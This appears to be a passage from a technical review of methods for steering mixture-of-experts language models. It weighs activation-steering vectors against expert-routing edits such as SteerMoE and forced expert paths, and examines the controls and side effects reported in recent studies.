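Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model can change its behaviour without changing its routes, so steering shouldn't need new ones. When they put a fixed prefix before coding requests to make the model decline them, the routing distributions hardly changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.01, compared with 0.41 between coding and translation requests. But the first comparison covers the same tokens with and without the prefix, while the second covers different texts, so much of the contrast could come from the tokens themselves.

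A better test is feasible, because both benchmarks score given answers and so allow fixed routing. For each estimator, an experimenter could compare four conditions, tuning the strength separately in each:

- the unmodified vector with free routing
- the unmodified vector with the experts and gate weights of the unsteered run
- the vector without its router-visible part, with no later correction
- the vector without an equally large random part

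If the second condition outperformed the first, that would indicate that rerouting weakens the vector. The fourth would show whether removing the router-visible part has more effect than removing any other part of the same size. It would also help to report how much of the vector's length each projection removes. Mixtral's routers read so few directions that removing them from a vector should change little unless the vector is unusually concentrated in those directions.

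### Why natural route changes matter less

RARE's premise seems to conflict with a finding by Caruzzo and colleagues. In their experiments, the route changes caused by a worked demonstration had small effects, and random vectors of the same length largely reproduced those effects. Du and colleagues also found that replacing the residual stream at one layer moved a model's judgement more than replacing that layer's router logits, in all 36 comparisons across nine models.

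These results can be reconciled because steering disturbs the routers in a different way. First, the added vectors are often much larger. The routing term in Caruzzo and colleagues' experiments was 2 to 6% as long as the stream, while steering vectors are often at least half as long as the stream. If route changes act mostly like noise, more of them would add more noise, which could hide the vector's intended effect without producing any particular behaviour of its own.

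The second difference is that a steering vector pushes the routers in the same direction at every token, favouring the same experts, whereas a demonstration changes the routes differently for each token. A demonstration produces inputs that also arise from ordinary text, but a steering vector may pair experts with inputs they rarely received during training. A constant push on the routers can have large effects. When Athmaram and colleagues forced experts into the route with a fixed bonus, which raised those experts' gate weights to about 0.96, far above normal, the format of the text changed.

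Averages over tokens can also hide cases where the route matters. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) reports that the choice of route matters little on tokens the model predicts with confidence and much more on uncertain ones. A steered behaviour may depend on a few such uncertain tokens, for example the first word of an answer, so comparing routes at those positions would be more informative than averaging over the whole text.

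### Whether shared experts make steering more robust

Zhang and colleagues found that representation engineering worked relatively well on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one of their six models with shared experts. They hypothesize that one reason is that shared experts respond to a steering vector as a dense layer does, even when the routed experts change. Their results for truthfulness and editing give this little support. The table shows how many points representation engineering added on each model.

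| Model | Shared experts | Truthfulness | Editing efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 0.0 | +23.0 |
| Phi-mini-MoE | none | +4.0 | +25.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | none | +0.5 | +16.5 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | none | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | +1.0 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek had the highest efficacy both before and after steering. Phi-mini, which has no shared experts, gained more from steering on both tasks. In the appendix test, DeepSeek benefited most from protecting the routes, although it should have benefited least if its shared experts already made ordinary steering robust.

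Shared experts seem to stabilise routing, partly just by contributing a large vector. When Caruzzo and colleagues scaled down the shared experts' output, the routes of two runs whose prompts differed by a demonstration grew further apart. Replacing that output with other content of the same size disturbed the routes less than removing it. This is the closest thing to a direct test, but nobody has published the same experiment with a steering vector. Removing shared experts from a model trained with them may also disturb it in ways that wouldn't arise in a model trained without them.

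Athmaram and colleagues' results also leave open whether shared experts make steering less effective. They found that forcing religious experts into the route had no effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and they suggest that the model's shared experts are part of the reason. But in Qwen1.5-MoE, which also has a shared expert, the same method made religious words 3.2 times as likely as a random path did.

### Ordinary vectors that worked

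Several groups have steered MoE models without protecting the routes, and most of them got clear effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by training a linear probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and mapping the probe's weights back to the residual stream.

The autonomy vector worked best. Over 50 test scenarios, a multiplier of 2 reduced the average number of times the model asked the user for help from 1.04 to 0.12, and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Above a multiplier of 5, the model stopped making tool calls. The vectors for persistence and willingness to take risks failed, although the risk probe predicted its trait as well as the probe behind a successful vector did. Steering only the generated tokens had no effect, which Yap attributes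 to the model's recurrent layers.

Yap reports that one successful vector was 12.8 times the stream's "RMS norm". If this means the vector was 12.8 times as long as the stream, normalisation would have left only about 8% of the original content, and the model could hardly have stayed coherent in 74% of scenarios. If RMS instead means the typical size of a single entry, the vector was about 28% as long as the stream (12.8/√2048), which seems more plausible.

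That vector, for eagerness to use tools, had opposite effects at different strengths. At a multiplier of 2, the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, it fell to 26%, and the model made more than three times as many tool calls as without steering. A change in which experts were selected could cause such a reversal, but so could neurons with different thresholds in a dense model. Repeating the test across strengths on prewritten text, with expert selection held fixed, could help separate these explanations.

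Two studies used the same method on a dense and an MoE model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added vectors for 821 concepts to Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, and to Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model without shared experts. They told each model that a researcher might have injected a thought and asked what the thought was about. At the best layer, 12.9% of Llama's coherent answers and 13.9% of Qwen's named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models answer correctly because the vector makes them talk about the concept, so these figures are a rough measure of steering. By that measure, routing did not make Qwen harder to steer than Llama.

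Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found a larger difference. They built mean-difference vectors for 53 traits, such as empathy, humour and curiosity, in the dense Qwen3-8B and in gpt-oss-20b. Average gains in gpt-oss were only 45 to 64% of those in Qwen, depending on the group of traits. gpt-oss already showed some traits strongly, which left less room for gains. This can't fully explain the gap, because both models had the same number of such traits in the clinical group, yet gpt-oss gained only 11.6 points on a 100-point scale while Qwen gained 18.4. Zeng and colleagues point to differences in post-training. The vectors may also have been shorter relative to the residual stream in gpt-oss. In addition, gpt-oss graded the answers of both models.

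Larger MoE models can also be steered. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* demonstrates steering of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, while it reasons, but gives no success rates. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that steering DeepSeek R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and that steering worked only when it began after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". When the researchers strengthened some features too much, the model returned to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent.

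Goodfire suspects that reasoning training enabled R1 to detect disturbances in its activations. Rerouting is another possible explanation, but it doesn't obviously predict a return to normal, since a stronger vector should push more tokens towards the same few experts. Running the same sweep on a dense reasoning model would show whether the effect requires routing.

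## Steering by changing which experts run

An experimenter can steer an MoE model by editing the router's scores so that chosen experts are added or removed while the layer's input stays the same. Adding a steering vector can also change which experts run, but only as a side effect. Dense models have no routers, so they can't be steered this way. In the first edited layer, the output changes only because of the choice of experts and their gate weights. Later layers then receive a different residual stream, so their experts also process different content.

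### The SteerMoE procedure

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced a method called SteerMoE, which has four steps.

1. Write pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest.
2. For each expert, compute the share of tokens on which the router selects it, once for the first inputs of the pairs (p₁) and once for the second (p₂).
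3. Rank the experts by the size of the risk difference, Δ = p₁ − p₂.
4. To promote the first behaviour, activate experts with the most positive Δ, deactivate those with the most negative Δ, or do both. Apply the edit at every token.

SteerMoE activates an expert by setting its score slightly above the highest in the layer, and deactivates one by setting its score slightly below the lowest, with a margin of, for example, 0.01. The router then selects the top k experts and computes gate weights as usual. Before changing any scores, SteerMoE converts the logits to log-probabilities. This subtracts the same number from each logit, so the example below uses the four plain logits from earlier sections, with k = 2 and Mixtral's gate convention.

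| Edit | Scores | Selected experts | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| SteerMoE activates expert 4 | 2, 1, 0, 2.01 | 4 and 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| SteerMoE deactivates expert 1 | −1.01, 1, 0, −1 | 2 and 3 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Add half a standard deviation to expert 3 | 2, 1, 0.6, −1 | 1 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Add 8 to expert 4 | 2, 1, 0, 7 | 4 and 1 | 0.99, 0.01 |

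Activation is the more drastic of SteerMoE's two edits. It gives half the weight to an expert that the router had ranked last, on every token, even those where the behaviour is irrelevant. Deactivation lets the router choose the replacement. Fayyaz and colleagues found that activating experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the text less fluent much sooner than deactivating the same number did.

They chose the risk difference because the log-odds ratio can give a high score to an expert whose count rises from 1 to 50, which may be noise. On one test of faithfulness, deactivating the 500 experts with the highest risk difference raised Qwen3's accuracy from 81% to 97%, while deactivating 500 chosen by log-odds raised it only to 82%.

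### Faithfulness to a supplied document

In these tests, Fayyaz and colleagues tried to make models answer from a document in the prompt rather than from memory. They ran questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, with and without the Wikipedia passage that answers each one, and compared which experts the models selected for the question's tokens alone.

They then tested six models on five datasets. In three of the datasets the document contradicts well-known facts, in one it lacks the answer, and in one several documents disagree. MCTest, an ordinary reading test, served as a control. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering.

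| Model | Experts activated / deactivated | Average of the five datasets | Document lacks the answer | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 / 500 | 57.8 → 68.6 | 47 → 59 | 95 → 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 / 100 | 56.2 → 66.8 | 37 → 43 | 95 → 98 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 10 / 75 | 44.6 → 52.8 | 29 → 39 | 98 → 95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 / 50 | 57.4 → 63.6 | 28 → 24 | 96 → 92 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 / 100 | 56.6 → 60.8 | 49 → 28 | 95 → 88 |
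| OLMoE | 0 / 50 | 62.6 → 65.8 | 26 → 38 | 84 → 83 |

Mixtral had the largest single gain, 27 points, on one of the datasets with false documents. But it also lost 21 points where it should have replied that the document lacked the answer, and 7 points on the control. The edit changed 110 of Mixtral's 256 experts (43%), compared with 8% of Qwen3's. A model with a few large experts probably can't lose so many without side effects.

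Faithfulness in this sense differs from truthfulness. Given a document stating that Google developed the iPod, the unsteered Qwen3 answered "Apple", while the steered model answered "Google".

The prompts in each pair also differ in length and in where the question appears, which is at the start of one and after a passage in the other. Some of the chosen experts may therefore respond to position or length rather than to the source of the answer. Adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt that lacks one would control for this. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a more tightly controlled contrast to build a steering direction for sycophancy, keeping the answer fixed and varying only whether the user has stated a belief.

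MCTest is also a weak control. Fayyaz and colleagues deactivated experts that were more active without a document, which may include experts that help recall facts. MCTest supplies a story with every question, so a loss of recall would hardly affect its scores. Questions without a document would be a better check.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that routing statistics don't predict the effect of removing a single expert on a single token. SteerMoE uses the difference in routing statistics between two conditions, and it edits dozens or hundreds of experts at every token.

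### Routing other languages through task experts

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first compared how four MoE models route translations of the same texts. Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers, and least in the middle layers. The better a model performed in a language, the more similar its middle-layer routing was for that language and English.

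They then tried to increase this overlap. To find the experts for mathematics, they took the share of tokens on which each expert runs in English mathematics problems and subtracted its share in general English text. They selected the experts for which this difference was above a threshold and raised their scores in the middle layers while the model answered in other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they did this for 22 experts in layers 8 to 35. The "soft" edit adds half the standard deviation of the token's logits to these experts' scores. The fourth row of the earlier example shows a case where this isn't enough to change which experts run. The "hard" edit is the same as SteerMoE's activation. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit.

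| Model | Mathematics, ten other languages | Mathematics, English | Medicine, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 → 71.5 | 89.6 → 89.2 | 63.8 → 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 → 78.0 | 95.2 → 94.8 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9 | 88.0 → 85.6 | 57.8 → 58.8 |

Results for single languages vary widely. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 62.0% in Swahili but fell from 86.0% to 83.2% in Chinese. For Bengali mathematics in Qwen3, the paper gives two different results. Accuracy rises from 77.6% to 82.4% in the caption of its opening figure, but only to 79.6% in the detailed results. With 250 questions, those are gains of 12 and 5 correct answers. The averages are more reliable, and Bandarkar and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant across languages. However, the best threshold and strength differed between models, and tuning could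 account for part of such small gains if it used the same questions.

Scores on English mathematics problems didn't improve, although the edit promotes the experts that these problems use. This suggests that the routers already select these experts often enough in English but too rarely in other languages. However, English scores were already high, which left less room for improvement.

The choice of layers mattered more than the other settings. Extending the edit slightly beyond the middle layers lowered performance, as did promoting experts that specialise in languages other than English. Deactivating experts never helped, whereas SteerMoE relies mostly on deactivation. This difference makes sense if multilingual failures come from underusing experts the model needs, and unfaithful answers come from overusing experts that compete with the document.

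Later work builds the overlap into the weights. *RA-MoE* (2026) fine-tunes the model, with the routing of English answers as the reference.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tried a similar method on English questions. They multiplied the router weights of about 1% of a model's experts, chosen for mathematics, biology, physics or chemistry. Average accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark rose from 81.7% to 83.3% in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and from 69.8% to 84.4% in gpt-oss-120b.

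The second gain probably has little to do with the choice of experts. Half of it came from chemistry, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 79.2%. Fine-tuning reached 79.8% and another expert-steering method 78.0%, so the unmodified model seems to have had a problem that any of the three methods could fix. The small gains are also hard to interpret. In gpt-oss-20b, multiplying the biology experts' weights by 5 raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%. Multiplying them by 0.1 should have the opposite effect, but it also raised accuracy, to 77.0%. Multiplying them by 50 lowered accuracy to 68.0%.

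### Shortening a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often find an answer early and then check it many times. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, used SteerMoE's edit to reduce this repeated checking. They had GPT-5.5 label each sentence or clause of the models' reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion, then looked for experts that the router selects more often during each behaviour.

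In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a linear probe on the router logits of nine layers predicted a token's label about as well as a probe on the best layer of the residual stream (F1 scores of 0.659 and 0.658). The same study also tested whether editing the experts changed the reasoning. It used development problems to choose the experts and four other benchmarks to test the edits. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the change in the number of generated tokens and the second is the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

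| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | −32% / 0.0 | −25% / +2.2 | −21% / −0.5 | −45% / +2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −23% / +0.6 | −22% / +2.1 | −20% / −0.3 | −30% / +1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −62% / +0.4 | −19% / 0.0 | −24% / +1.5 | −63% / +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −33% / +1.1 | −31% / +3.3 | −38% / +0.5 | −56% / +0.5 |

The median token saving was 30.4%. Applying the same edit to the same number of randomly chosen experts made the text longer in 14 of the 16 cases and often lowered accuracy. A system prompt asking for concise reasoning saved fewer tokens than the expert edit in all 16 cases.

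Every expert set that did best on the development problems suppressed planning, even though the goal was to reduce excessive checking. On 100 problems from MATH500, suppressing Qwen3's planning experts shortened its output by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts lengthened it by 5%, and suppressing execution experts by 52%. Wang and colleagues explain that each new round of checking begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again". With fewer reflection sentences, the model writes fewer expressions of doubt but still starts new rounds of checking.

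They tested this explanation by splitting Qwen3.6's reasoning at its first answer. Suppressing planning experts before that point only moved the first answer from 441 tokens to 422. Suppressing them only after the first answer reproduced the whole reduction in length. This also raised accuracy from 84% to 97%, but the gain seems specific to the smaller test, since steering raised accuracy on the full benchmark by only 0.4 points. Unsteered runs may have reached the token limit before giving a final answer.

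"Planning expert" therefore describes when an expert runs, and the model can still plan without these experts. Wang and colleagues regenerated the text from 314 points after the first answer. Without steering, the next plan opened a new approach in 23 cases and wrapped up in 23. With planning experts suppressed, it opened a new approach in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68. The suppression had to be continuous, because when it lasted for only a short window, the model stopped reasoning soon afterwards in 6% of cases, compared with 17% under continuous suppression and 5% with none.

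The edit makes reasoning cheaper but doesn't make the model better at it. Promoting the experts for a behaviour did not reliably improve accuracy.

### Forcing a path of experts

SteerMoE selects experts one by one. Athmaram and colleagues instead forced tokens along a path of chosen experts, one per layer. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and, in each layer, took the expert that most often ranked first. They added 8 to that expert's logit, usually in layers 16 to 31, and let the router choose the other seven experts.

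They first tried to change the format of the output, using Ye and colleagues' example of the colon, whose path through the experts depends on its role. In layers 8 to 39, they routed a colon that introduces a Python type along the path for colons in clock times, then let the model continue. The share of digits in the text rose from 0.087 to 0.792, whereas a path of random experts under the same bias gave 0.018. The model wrote strings such as "188108824081", so the path produced digits more than actual times.

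They next targeted a topic, religion. They built the path from Chinese words, which share no tokens with English ones, so the effect couldn't come from repeating the words used to build it. On 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as under a random path. The ratio was 12.4 for a second list of words, held out when building the path, but the generated text hardly changed in either case.

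Athmaram and colleagues suggest that a digit in the context makes another digit more likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. They hypothesise that religion words lack this self-reinforcing effect.

The two paths' different results may simply reflect how likely each path made its target tokens. The religion path raised the probability of religion words from 0.12% to 0.83% per token. At that rate, only about 15% of 20-token continuations would contain one. The clock-time path raised the probability of time tokens to more than 40%, so it had a much better chance of starting a run of digits. A fairer test would compare a format and a topic after raising both to the same initial probability.

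Athmaram and colleagues tried forcing the paths for nine topics. Religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Forcing the nature path made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. Forcing a topic's path therefore doesn't always promote that topic, even if paths group tokens by meaning, as Ye and colleagues argue.

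### The gate-weight confound

Adding 8 to an expert's logit changes both which expert runs and how much the others contribute. It multiplies the expert's odds against the other selected experts by e⁸, or about 3,000, which would raise a gate weight of 0.01 to 0.97. In Qwen3, the top-ranked expert naturally has a weight of about 0.42, while a forced expert has about 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the other seven. Each steered layer's output therefore comes almost entirely from one expert.

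The target expert's routing weight alone has a large effect. With a bias of 6, the expert already ranked first in every steered layer, but raising the bias to 8 still more than tripled the probability of clock-time tokens, from 0.139 to 0.457.

Athmaram and colleagues used three controls to test whether the expert's identity also matters. Each control expert received the same bias as the religion expert. The last two columns give the probability of religion words under the religion path divided by their probability under the control.

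| Control experts | What they share with the religion experts | First word list | Held-out word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The bias | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Frequency-matched | The bias and how often the router selects them | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Norm-matched | The bias and the length of their output | 6.6 | 1.5 |

All the ratios are above 1, so the choice of experts matters. But on the held-out list, the religion path did only 1.5 times as well as experts with equally long outputs. Output length may therefore explain much of the 12.4-fold rise.

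These controls compare experts at unnaturally high weights, so they don't show what the religion experts do when the router selects them normally. The earlier test was closer to normal routing. It set the expert's weight to 0.42, but the model then rescaled it to 0.55. Religion words became 3.45 times as likely as without steering, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 9.8, and the effect on the held-out list wasn't significant.

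Athmaram and colleagues also removed a religion expert where the router had selected it naturally. This lowered the probability of religion words by only 0.09 percentage points more than removing a norm-matched expert did, and the interval for that difference included zero. Other experts may have compensated. The experiments show that these experts can promote religion words when forced to dominate, but not that the model normally depends on them for this.

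SteerMoE's activation rule limits this problem by setting an activated expert's score only slightly above the highest other score, so when it activates one expert in a layer, that expert's share of the routed weight can't rise much above one half.

### Why the religion path failed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite

Religion words were 0.2 times as likely under the religion path as under a random path in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE, and 3.2 times as likely in Qwen1.5-MoE.

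In DeepSeek, an average of 83% of a topic's words had the same top expert in a given layer, compared with 64% in Qwen3. Besides the shared experts discussed earlier, Athmaram and colleagues point to DeepSeek's many small experts, because promoting any single one may not concentrate a topic.

The way models scale their gate weights may also contribute. OLMoE's gate weights don't sum to one, so the same bias raised its total routed weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. With this higher total, the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its normal value, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28. They report this correction only for OLMoE, so the DeepSeek result may partly reflect a change in the total weight.

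Steering with a single expert is easier when each expert does very little. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* studies small models whose experts have one neuron each. Moving the routing towards an expert for time raised the probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49, and the text became more predictable.

### The cost to other abilities

The published side effects of expert edits and steering vectors come from different models and tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

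| Intervention | Model | Gain on the target | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE, faithfulness | Qwen3-30B-A3B | +10.8 | 0 on MCTest |
| SteerMoE, faithfulness | Mixtral-8x7B | +4.2 | −7 on MCTest |
| Promoting mathematics experts | Phi-3.5-MoE | +1.4 in other languages | −2.4 in English |
| Activation addition, truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B (dense) | +10.3 | −16.6 on MMLU |
| ODESteer, truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B (dense) | +14.9 | +1.0 on MMLU |

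The last two rows come from *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026). Activation addition removed more than half of Gemma's margin over guessing on MMLU, while ODESteer, a more recent activation-steering method, did not reduce it. Side effects vary as much within each approach as between the two, so a well-chosen vector can do as little harm as a well-chosen set of experts. MMLU is a more demanding test of side effects than MCTest, where most of the models scored about 95% before steering.

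No general-ability scores exist for forced paths. Athmaram and colleagues measured how unlikely OLMoE's steered clock-time text was under the unmodified model. Even with the total weight held at its normal value, the text's surprisal averaged 5.9 nats per token, compared with 0.8 for unsteered text. Such an edit is useful for studying the routers but would be a poor way to control a model in use.

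### Choosing between experts and vectors

Deactivating experts has worked best against behaviors that the model overuses, such as answering from memory or rechecking answers. Activating them has worked when the model has an ability but doesn't fully use it, as with mathematics in Swahili. Both methods are more promising in models with many small experts than in Mixtral. Neither can directly change the computation in shared experts.

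Steering vectors seem better suited than routing changes to controlling topic and tone. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector changed what GPT-2 XL wrote about, whereas the religion path barely changed Qwen3's text. Vectors also suit behaviours that don't seem to need new routes. Zhang and colleagues argue that truthfulness is one of these behaviours, and RARE improved it while preserving the model's routes.

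A direct comparison would be more useful than these rules of thumb, but Zhang and colleagues compare RARE with SteerMoE only on a safety task. An experimenter could apply both methods to the same model and tune each on a separate set of questions until both improve faithfulness equally. The experimenter could then compare their side effects on questions without a document and on perplexity for ordinary text. The same number of randomly chosen experts and a random vector of the same length would serve as controls.
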